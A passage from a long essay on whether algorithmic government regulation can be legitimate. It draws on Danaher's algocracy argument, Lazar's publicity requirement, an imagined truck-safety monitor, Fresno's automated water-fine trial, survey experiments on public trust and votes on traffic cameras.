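Some legal scholars think procedural safeguards miss a deeper problem. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, distinguishes code-driven regulation, in which programmers translate rules into software, from data-driven regulation, in which software learns patterns from past cases. She starts from the fact that ordinary law is text, which people can interpret in different ways. This can be inconvenient, but it lets people argue that a rule doesn't fit their case, and lets judges agree.

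A law might cut the benefits of people who run a "joint household". A woman who rents a room to a friend can tell a judge that they buy their own food and keep their money apart. If software applies the law, a programmer has to decide in advance what the phrase means, and the easiest definition is that two people have the same address. The software then cuts her benefit without giving her a chance to make her argument. A data-driven system might instead cut it because people with similar records have often turned out to be living as couples. She then has no definition to dispute, since the decision is based on her resemblance to other people.

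Under the rule of law, legal rules bind the government as well as the public, whereas under rule by law the government uses them as an instrument and escapes their constraints. Smuha fears that software makes it easier to slide from the first to the second, because officials can change what a law means in practice without changing its text. Smuha calls this "algorithmic rule by law". Under Robodebt, for example, the government claimed money that the statute did not entitle it to. The scheme ended because a person went to court, so the older protections did work, but they took more than four years.

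One reply is that human officials are often just as hard to challenge. Before credit scores, a bank manager could turn down a woman like OQ because he disliked her accent and tell her she was a poor risk, perhaps without knowing his real reason. Green himself says officials face a dilemma, because strict rules treat everyone alike but ignore individual circumstances, while discretion takes account of circumstances but lets in prejudice. Dutch officials and judges enforced the all-or-nothing childcare rule for years without software making them do so.

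Software can be easier to test than a human decision-maker. An expert can run a model a thousand times with only the applicant's nationality changed, which is impossible with a bank manager. But the test requires access to the system, which the organisation that owns it usually controls. The advantage therefore depends on the kind of disclosure that the CJEU now requires and that the Dutch state refused to give.

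A successful challenge could also do more good against software than against an official. When a tribunal finds a fault in a formula, the authority can correct every case the formula decided, whereas an official's colleagues may go on misreading a law after a judge has corrected him. At present, authorities often don't have to correct the other cases. The Australian government went on averaging incomes in its Robodebt scheme after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method. A law could require an authority that loses such a case to stop using the formula while it either appeals or rechecks everyone whose case the formula decided. Such a law could have ended Robodebt for everybody after the first few people won at the tribunal.

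## If it works, is it thereby legitimate?

Robodebt was easy to condemn because it had no legal basis and claimed money that people did not owe. A lawful, accurate and effective system is a better test of whether results alone can give a regulator the right to rule. Such a system would meet O'Reilly's four conditions even if the people it governed could not follow its reasoning.

Suppose a government fits trucks with monitors that read steering, braking and hundreds of other signals. When the software predicts a crash, it orders the driver to park within 20 minutes and then blocks the engine for eight hours. A lottery decides which half of the country's trucks get the monitor in a year-long trial. The trucks with monitors have 600 serious crashes, which kill 60 people, while the others have 1,000, which kill 100. The software learned from millions of past journeys, and not even its engineers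 can say why it stopped a particular driver on a particular night.

During the trial the monitor issues 50,000 orders and prevents about 400 crashes, or roughly one for every 125 orders. The other 124 drivers would have arrived safely without the order, and each loses perhaps $200 in pay. The orders cost drivers $10 million, or $250,000 for each life saved, which is cheap by the usual standards of road safety.

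### Results, procedures or both

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure's legitimacy only by its results. The truck monitor easily passes their test, and the drivers' confusion matters only if it leads to something worse, such as sabotage. Pure proceduralists doubt that anybody can know the ideal outcome in advance, so they look for virtues in the procedure itself, such as letting the people it affects understand it and contribute to it. The monitor fails by their standard, however many lives it saves.

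Danaher prefers a mixed account, in which both results and procedure matter, because relying on either alone has implausible consequences. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a respectful and inclusive committee could legitimately adopt a plan that clearly led to disaster. The mixed account avoids both conclusions but doesn't specify how to weigh results against procedure, so its supporters still have to decide whether saving 40 lives a year justifies 50,000 orders that nobody can explain.

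Political scientists divide the subject differently. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput, which concerns what happens in between. Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), in *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur*, apply the scheme to government algorithms:

- **Input:** how well democratic processes carry citizens' preferences into the design and use of the algorithm.
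- **Throughput:** how far the way the algorithm reaches its results meets the demands of democracy and the rule of law.
- **Output:** how much the results contribute to things that citizens value.

Output is the instrumentalists' concern. Input and throughput split the proceduralists' concern into who has a say and how officials use their power.

Meijer and his colleagues describe legitimacy broadly as an internalised willingness to obey. That is closer to perceived legitimacy than to a right to rule, and Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that much writing on automated decisions blurs the two. Perceptions can be wrong, as when the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. People also become less inclined to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life, so after ten years in every cab the truck monitor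 would probably seem legitimate even if it was not.

Stone and Mittelstadt also object to treating accuracy or efficiency as a source of legitimacy. They separate the question of who may hold power from how it should be used and for what ends. A retired doctor may be right that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take his cigarettes. If a private company secretly installed the truck monitor and began stopping vehicles on public roads, it would save the same 40 lives but have no right to stop anyone. This seems a decisive objection to pure instrumentalism, unless its defenders can show that letting competent strangers take charge always ends badly.

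Consent could settle who may hold power, but Stone and Mittelstadt find that it seldom works for automated decisions, because people can't avoid them or understand what they would be agreeing to. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which a parliament could give by passing a law that lets the ministry use the monitor. But they also count the software's designers as holders of power, and a vote for safer roads doesn't obviously authorise whatever method a supplier's software has learned.

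### Six threats to a government's legitimacy

In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) identify six threats to input, throughput and output legitimacy, and argue that no single remedy will deal with them all. In the Dutch article from 2021, Meijer and colleagues describe two threats of each type and suggest remedies. The last column of the table applies their list to the truck monitor.

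| Type | Threat | Remedies | The truck monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Elected politicians lose control, because developers make political choices or the system changes as it learns | Expert staff for parliament, and no commercial software unless its workings are fully clear | Parliament can choose the goal but can't examine the method |
| Input | Citizens have no part in the design | Participation in design and monitoring | Drivers could help to decide how long the rest should be |
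| Throughput | The software falls short of legal requirements, such as privacy | A legal test before use, and an outside supervisor | A supervisor could check what the monitor records and who sees it |
| Throughput | Checks and balances fail, because nobody can see the reasons and responsibility evaporates | Transparency, and a clear division of responsibility | The law can name who answers for the monitor, but that person can't give reasons |
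| Output | The system costs a lot and achieves little | Compulsory cost-benefit analysis and regular audits | It passes, so long as the trial's results last |
| Output | The system has unwanted effects, such as bias or the loss of human contact | Critics on the design team, and a right to have a person reconsider | Nobody knows until somebody measures whom it stops |

Ordinary administrative work could remove most of the obstacles on this list. The lack of reasons would remain, and it weakens both parliament's control and the checks on the ministry.

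The list does not show how much of one type of legitimacy can make up for a lack of another. Meijer and colleagues acknowledge that an effective system can have high output legitimacy and still violate basic standards of fair administration. Many systems are not effective, however. The English hospital score and Senegal's audit algorithm failed on output, so their regulators had no good results to weigh against any loss of understanding.

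### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

Danaher's own argument starts from the political philosopher David Estlund, who showed where a concern for results might lead:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and a procedure's legitimacy depends on reaching them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are likelier to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
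4. Therefore legitimacy favours rule by an elite of the knowledgeable, which Estlund calls epistocracy.

Estlund presents this as a threat, since he thinks rulers must be able to justify their procedures with reasons that people can understand and could reasonably accept. Experts may fail to do so because they know more than they can put into words, because they can't explain what they know to the public, or because people keep deferring to them long after everyone has forgotten why.

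Danaher thinks that software poses the same threat in a worse form. People may adopt an algorithm because it is better than they are at reaching good outcomes, just as they might hand power to experts. The result is what he calls algocracy, a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He doesn't mean that computers seize power for their own ends, and he uses the word neutrally. His argument is short:

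1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. Therefore reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

He separates this from the more familiar complaint that governments and companies collect data secretly, which he calls the hiddenness concern. That concern is about privacy and control over personal information, while the opacity concern is about the reasoning behind decisions. If the ministry asked every truck driver's permission to collect his data and gave him a full copy, nothing would be hidden, but a driver still wouldn't know why the monitor had stopped him.

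Danaher illustrates the gradual loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space, so that unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know this is done for efficiency, but they could not find anything without the software, whereas they could in a warehouse arranged by type of product. He fears that people will lose their understanding of public decisions in the same way. He thinks that when the state coerces people, it isn't enough for them to know a system's general purpose. They need not understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses.

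Danaher gives three reasons why it would be exceptionally difficult to build only systems that people can understand. Companies and governments have strong interests in secrecy, machine learning produces rules that even programmers may be unable to interpret, and each new algorithm works on top of many others. If a small group of programmers did understand the whole system, that would bring back Estlund's problem of rule by experts.

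Some of the premises in these two arguments are about facts and others are about values, so different kinds of evidence bear on them.

| Claim | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes make a procedure legitimate | Moral | Cases such as the ill-treated witness |
| Some people or systems know better how to reach them | Empirical | OSHA's simulations support it, and Senegal's audits count against it |
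| Putting them in charge leads to better outcomes | Empirical | Trials, such as the imaginary one with trucks |
| Legitimacy requires that people can understand and take part | Moral | Cases in which a baffling system does good |
| Relying on algorithms reduces understanding and participation | Empirical | How systems work in practice |

The last claim is too general. In Surat's permit market, a factory owner could work out his fine from the meter reading. Software made that system easier to follow than the old one, in which a factory's treatment depended on an auditor's report. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns (2018) replies to Danaher that many systems use methods people can interpret, such as decision trees, and that techniques for explaining the outputs of complex models are promising.

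The understandable method may be less accurate, but the loss can be small, as it was with the simple injury count in the OSHA simulations. A ministry could run the same comparison before claiming that it needed an opaque monitor. If a monitor with ten published rules saved 36 lives a year and the opaque one saved 40, then giving drivers reasons they could follow would mean four more deaths a year. Whether to accept those deaths is a moral question, but parliament could at least debate it knowing the number.

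### Can people resist it, or learn to live with it?

Morozov wants citizens to resist such systems, even to the point of sabotage. Danaher doubts that resistance would work, because the devices that collect the data are everywhere and people depend on them. He also thinks resisting would often be wrong. Software can help an understaffed tax authority find evasion that would otherwise cost public services money, and can help an electricity grid use more renewable power.

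Danaher also cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that the privileged majority dislikes automated profiling because human officials would favour them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own prejudices into software, and the racial gap in American tax audits supports his caution. But he accepts that a carefully designed system might be fairer than an official, so dismantling one may mean giving up fairness as well as results, such as the 40 lives a year that the truck monitor saves.

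Danaher then considers four ways to keep the systems while restoring people's understanding:

- **Human review.** Reviewers can't assess reasoning that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, most citizens and judges would still depend on experts to explain them, and so the experts would rule.
- **Improving human minds.** Drugs or implants might help people to think better. Modest improvements would narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts, but not the gap between people and a model with billions of components.
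- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens can record officials just as officials record them. But a driver with a video of his whole journey has only more data, and still no idea what the software made of it.
- **Personal algorithms.** Everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them. People would depend on whoever built the assistant, and would be taking its word instead of understanding. Danaher notes that strong chess players could do badly in teams with computers because they second-guessed the machine too often. He also considers merging people with the software, which he finds speculative and possibly self-defeating, since the individual whose participation mattered might not survive it.

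He concludes that combining review with improved minds is the most workable answer, but that the improvements may not arrive in time.

Personal assistants have become more realistic since he wrote, because anybody can now show an official letter to a chatbot. This would help a great deal when the rule is simple. A chatbot could have told someone with a Robodebt letter that averaging had misrepresented her pay. It could do much less about the truck monitor unless the ministry gave it access to the model.

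His case against human review depends on a demanding standard. He admits that people already rely on experts to explain many public decisions, but regards this as a compromise they should escape if they can. Yet if it is enough that a competent, independent person who reports to the public can challenge a system, then experts are a safeguard as well as a danger. An independent body that tested the truck monitor would not govern anyone, because it could not order drivers off the road.

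### What rulers owe the ruled

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads rulers to breach their duties to the public or violate the public's rights. He also argues that algorithms do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense, so the standards that philosophers apply to human rulers don't apply to them with the same force. If he is right, critics of algocracy would need a new basis for their objection.

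The first half of this is persuasive. Few drivers know how a city times its traffic lights, and the lights coerce people, yet it would be odd to call them a threat to legitimate government. Volkov's view can explain why. A 40-second wait breaches nobody's rights, but losing a night's pay might, if the state owes people reasons before taking their earnings.

Software can't break a promise or neglect a duty, but this matters less for regulation as it exists, because a ministry chose the truck monitor and can switch it off. The ministry still has its duties when it carries out its decisions by machine. Volkov's problem would arise in full only if the software ruled with no human authority behind it.

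Another reply to Danaher, like the earlier one about bank managers, is that people are opaque too. Researchers who studied bail hearings found that judges claimed to weigh many factors, including a defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If the judges did not know their own reasons, a defendant who heard their explanations learned little about why he was in jail. Danaher would then be comparing an ideal official with a real algorithm.

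This weakens his argument but doesn't defeat it. A reason can justify a decision even if it did not cause it. If a judge has to state her grounds for detaining someone, the decision can be overturned on appeal when those grounds are bad, whatever her real reasons were. The only ground for the truck monitor's decisions is that its predictions have been useful in the past. That ground is the same for every driver, so a driver can dispute the statistics but nothing specific to his own case.

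Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, turns from that driver to everyone else. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. He argues that any such power, even when used well, is in tension with individual freedom, with people's equal standing and with their ability to run their society together. It therefore has to meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. So those in power owe an explanation to the whole community, not only to the person whose case they decided.

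He thinks software makes this more urgent because it concentrates power. Influencing bail decisions across many American jurisdictions used to require going through legislatures or courts. The head of Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, could do it by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

Lazar's requirement is in one way easier to meet than Danaher's. A truck driver need not understand why he was stopped if the public can see who authorised the monitor, what it learned from and how well it works. But *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view as also requiring those in power to show that the system reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. The truck monitor might be stopping drivers because they drift out of lane, or because older trucks from poorer regions crash more often. Stopping drivers on either basis could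 save lives, but the public might accept only the first. Outside testers could learn a lot about why the monitor stops drivers by changing one input at a time, so a model that nobody fully understands might still partly satisfy Lazar, provided the ministry gave them access.

The 2026 paper *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* also argues that a government could meet every technical requirement and still achieve only "authoritarian efficiency" if the people in charge could not justify their authority, answer for it or be corrected. On this view, the truck monitor's legitimacy depends less on the model than on whether drivers could get the ministry to change the monitor.

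### Should people be able to break the law?

The monitor makes it impossible for a driver to carry on, rather than punishing one who does, and some critics would object to that even if everybody understood how it worked. *Algocracy as Hypernudging* (Danaher, 2017) explains the difference using Yeung's distinction between two kinds of regulation. Under command and control, the law sets a limit on alcohol, the police test drivers and the courts punish those who exceed it. Under design-based regulation, an interlock stops the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

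An unbreakable rule allows no exceptions that its designers failed to foresee. A man who has drunk too much may be the only person who can drive his bleeding daughter to hospital. Under an ordinary law he can still drive, and a court can excuse him later, but an ignition interlock stops the car from starting. The electronic truck logs caused a milder version of this problem for tired drivers who wanted a nap.

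People who break a bad law help to change it. In 1960 Black students in the American South sat at lunch counters reserved for white customers, and the arrests that followed drew public attention and gave courts cases to decide. If software had kept the students out, there would have been no arrests, and the public and the courts would have had far less to argue about.

Officials can resist too. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government agencies as places where people with different judgements clash, and argues that a liberal state depends on this. The framers of the US Constitution counted on such conflict to restrain power, but could not foresee software that carries out orders at once. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) goes further and argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation more than Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, an almost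 all-powerful sovereign whose subjects could still resist if he tried to kill them.

The evidence on officials is mixed. Lawyers' warnings did not stop Robodebt, and Dutch officials went along with the all-or-nothing childcare rule. Friction is a safeguard, but it is unreliable and also slows down good laws.

The main answer to the objection is that enforcement protects other people. When a drunk driver is free to break the law, others bear part of the risk without having chosen it. People don't drive drunk to protest against the alcohol limit. The freedom to disobey matters most where a law is disputed or where breaking it mainly affects the person who breaks it. An interlock is therefore much easier to defend than software that prevents people from joining an unauthorised march.

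A government can also keep most of the benefit without making the rule unbreakable. The interlock could have an emergency button that starts the car and alerts the police, and the driver would have to explain himself the next day. Some drunk drivers would press it, but they would be reporting themselves. People could again break the law for a good reason and answer for it afterwards.

Acting on a prediction needs further justification, because the driver has done nothing wrong. States already restrict innocent people, for example when they quarantine travellers or close a road below an avalanche slope, but the reason is plain and the restriction usually applies to everyone in the same position. The truck monitor's orders apply to particular drivers, most of whom would not have crashed. Paying each of these drivers the lost $200 would move the cost to the public, which gets the benefit. At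 $250,000 per life saved, the public could afford it.

Software can also steer people without blocking them. Yeung calls this hypernudging when a system keeps rearranging a person's options in response to data about him. A gentler truck monitor might suggest a rest stop when a driver was most likely to give in. He could refuse, but Danaher reports the criticism that nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them. Lazar's publicity requirement would count against a system that had to stay secret to work, but not against one that openly told drivers they were tired.

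Being open with drivers might also save more lives. A speed limit lets a driver know how to avoid a fine, but a driver the monitor has stopped twelve times in a year doesn't know what to do differently. If the monitor could show him that he starts drifting to the left after nine hours, he could plan an earlier rest and perhaps avoid another order to stop. An instrumentalist who cared only about crashes would therefore have a reason to want that explanation too.

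## Do the people it governs accept it?

A ministry that installed the imaginary truck monitor would have to keep it running for years among drivers who can vote, complain and disconnect it. It would need them to believe that the monitor was legitimate, although their belief would not determine whether it was. Ordinary regulators depend on such beliefs because inspectors catch so few offenders. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to obey police and courts whose procedures they think are fair, even when a decision goes against them. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) summarises his research along with later work that gives more weight to the outcomes of decisions, since people who disagree with a ruling tend to think the court less legitimate.

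Some evidence suggests that fair treatment also affects what firms do. For *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig gave a broad sample of Vietnamese firms the chance to comment on draft regulations. These firms' views of the government's regulatory authority improved more than other firms' did, and the firms were more likely to let in government-linked auditors.

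Software that detects every violation might seem to make this goodwill unnecessary. A city in California tried such a system.

### Fresno's water meters

Fresno has restricted summer lawn watering to three nights a week since the mid-1990s. In 2016 its five part-time inspectors issued 3,113 fines, and 68% of households broke the rule at least once that summer. By then every single-family house had a smart meter that sent a reading every fifteen minutes, but the city used the meters only for billing and finding leaks.

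From July to September 2018, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, randomly assigned some households to automatic enforcement and left the others to the inspectors. The meters could not distinguish indoor from outdoor use, so the software treated hourly use above a set amount, 300 gallons in the city's own version, as lawn watering. A household got a warning for its first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third.

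The share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%. But about twelve times as many households called the city to complain or to dispute a penalty. The day after the trial ended, the city suspended fines, and the following April its council voted unanimously to ban fines based on meter readings.

Automatic enforcement led to only 1,747 extra calls among about 40,000 households, fewer than one for every three households fined, but many residents also called council members. Wealthy households and heavy users complained the most, although they cut their water use by about the same proportion as everyone else. The council was therefore responding to a fairly small group that had the most to lose.

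Cutting the fines to a quarter of their normal level made almost no difference to complaints, so money was probably not the main grievance. Callers wanted to know why they had received a notice, worried about their lawns or claimed that the meter was faulty. Some objected to the trial itself because it gave neighbours different limits by lottery, which a permanent scheme would not have done.

Residents may also have put up with the old rule because hardly anybody enforced it. The council both banned the meter fines and relaxed the rule, which suggests that some of the anger was about the restriction itself. But among households that received a warning, those under automatic enforcement were about 50% more likely to call than those under the inspectors. The enforcement method therefore seems to have mattered too, although the inspectors may have caught a different kind of household.

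### Who makes the decision

Survey experiments can separate such causes because researchers can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an experiment that Starke and Lünich ran in Germany. They gave 572 people a text about the EU's annual budget. In one version, politicians decided the budget. In another, an AI system decided it, and in a third, politicians chose among the AI's suggestions. Everybody saw the same chart of how the money would be spent. The table shows how ratings of the two versions involving AI differed, on a five-point scale, from ratings of the version with politicians alone.

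| What people rated | AI alone | Politicians choosing among AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens have a say | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Whether the process is fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Whether the budget will achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Whether they accept the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

The budget was identical, so the ratings differed only because of who had decided it. Distrust of politicians did not raise the AI's ratings. People gave the politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens have a say, and gave the AI even less. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and most had been to university, so these differences may not be the same size in the general public.

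Waldman and Martin compared how process and outcome affect perceived legitimacy. Their 599 American participants each read 30 short descriptions of government decisions, such as which potholes to repair or which prisoners to release early, and rated the legitimacy of each decision from −100 to 100. Each participant read only about decisions by officials or only about decisions by a computer program. The share of decisions described as wrong varied from 10% to 50%, and descriptions of the program's decisions also included one of three statements about oversight.

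Each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the program's rating by about 11 points, and people rated the program about 13 points lower for parole or health care, where the stakes are higher, than for potholes. But a single sentence about process could outweigh both effects. Ratings were 11 points higher if the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the program than if it had only told citizens about it. They were 23 points lower if it did neither.

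On these estimates, people would consider a supervised program that is wrong 40% of the time about as legitimate as an unsupervised, undisclosed one that is wrong 10% of the time. Participants may have reasonably assumed that the professional would correct mistakes, but experiments suggest that many human reviewers achieve little. It is alarming that an agency could gain a lot of perceived legitimacy from a purely symbolic review.

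They also penalized officials more than the program for errors and for relying on general data about people's online browsing. Officials lost about 15 points for each extra 10 percentage points of error, compared with 11 for the program, and 23 points for using the browsing data, compared with 8. People may think that officials are nosier, more biased, or worse at making sense of so much data.

*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) found experimentally that explanations and the ability to contest a decision made people see it as fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. The contrast with Waldman and Martin may come partly from the wording of their worst case, which stated outright that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, something no real agency would announce.

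### Explanations, good and bad

Governments often respond to distrust by publishing code. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen compared this approach with explaining decisions, using two hypothetical cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. It also partly raised trust in the official involved, though the effects were inconsistent across the two cases.

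*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in a different cultural setting. FORRT's replication database records the result as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too.

This seems to support the European judges who ruled that handing over an algorithm is not an explanation. But people may not be good judges of explanations. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that an explanation in any form increased both trust and behaviour that depends on trust. They suggest that people may simply appreciate the government's effort to explain. If so, a vague or misleading explanation could work nearly as well as a good one. A better test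 would include some wrong decisions and check whether the explanation lowers trust in those while raising it in the correct ones.

### Whose opinion counts

Most people who answer surveys about welfare software will never depend on it. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, many of whom were on benefits. In two of the three studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

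On average, Americans would accept 2.4 more wrong rejections per 100 claims to shorten the wait by a week, and Britons would accept 5. In both countries, claimants leaned further towards the public servant than other people did, by about 6 points on the scale. This modest gap remained when the AI was faster. A third study, in which Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, suggests that this is because claimants cared nearly as much as others about wrong rejections but only half as much about speed.

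People not on benefits also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers quite well. Telling people they could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. This is discouraging for governments that offer appeals to make automation acceptable, though appeals are still worth having because they correct mistakes.

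Similar differences appear worldwide between workers and executives, who are more likely to commission such systems than to have their pay cut by one. In a 2020 survey of 142 countries reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI making decisions, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

Public approval cannot make a system legitimate, partly because it can hide disapproval among the people most affected. Suppose a fifth of the population is on benefits, and 30% of them and 60% of everyone else approve of a fraud detector. A poll would find 54% in favour, although most of the people it could accuse did not approve. Amsterdam suspended its welfare-fraud score, Smart Check, after criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*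 (2025), Smart Check had disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason.

### What the surveys miss

The experiments would not have predicted the reaction in Fresno. The city told every household about the trial in advance. Its letters gave the time of the violation, the amount of water and the schedule of fines, and residents who called could speak to a person. The first violation brought only a warning. Participants in the online experiments would probably have rated this scheme fairly highly.

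People in these studies usually have nothing to lose. Waldman and Martin's participants were paid $1.70 to rate 30 decisions in about ten minutes, or 20 seconds each. Many had presumably never dealt with such a program, so they were reacting to a sentence about it. They also answered only once, and opinions may change after a second fine or five years without problems. Dong and colleagues partly avoided this by surveying people on benefits, but no one's payment depended on the answers.

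Fresno's residents did have something to lose, but the trial lasted only three months. The extra calls had stopped by December, after the city suspended fines, so nobody knows whether the complaints would have faded or grown if the trial had continued.

### Votes on cameras

Americans have voted on traffic cameras for years and keep rejecting them, even though the cameras' safety record and small fines ought to make them easy to accept.

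| Place and year | Vote against cameras |
|---|---|
| Houston, 2010 | 52.8% |
| Mukilteo, Washington, 2010 | 70.1% |
| Anaheim, California, 2010 | 72.9% |
| Cleveland, 2014 | 77.5% |
| Arizona, 2026 | 61% |

The 2010 results come from Safety+Health's *Cities vote on red-light camera enforcement*. Cleveland voters rejected the cameras in all 332 precincts, according to Autoblog's *Public opinion swings hard against traffic cameras* (2014). A campaigning website's *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* (2025) counts about 1.26 million voters in twelve states, most of whom voted no.

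Such votes tend to happen where cameras are already unpopular, because a town that is content with them has little reason to hold one. Arizona's result is less open to this objection because the whole state voted. *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (ABC15, 2026) reports that 61% approved Proposition 319 on 3 November. The measure bans traffic enforcement cameras, with a few exceptions for systems already in place (*Proposition 319*, The State Press, 2026). Tucson's council had until the end of the year to sign a contract for cameras or lose the option. It voted against signing, citing low public support (Cree, *Tucson City Council votes down potential return of speed cameras*, 2026).

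The campaign in Arizona set privacy rights against safety at junctions (Wong, 2026, in *2026 Election*). Privacy can't fully explain the opposition to cameras, because the measure didn't restrict police plate readers, which record the movements of drivers who have done nothing wrong. A simpler reason is that a driver who gets a ticket knows what the camera cost him, while the person he would otherwise have hit never learns that it prevented a crash.

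Unlike an opinion poll, a referendum can also change the law. The 61% vote against Arizona's cameras removes most cities' authority to install them, though it does not show that the cameras were illegitimate before November. The decision was the voters' to make even if it was a bad one, and people may die at junctions because of it.

People who are few in number, or who work for a private company, can't usually settle the matter this way. Uber's drivers went to court instead, and some trucking companies bought logging devices that let them falsify their hours. Most of the people Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud did nothing, and a regulator can easily mistake such silence for acceptance. An agency that wants to know what people think of its system should therefore ask those it has penalised, including the ones who never complained.
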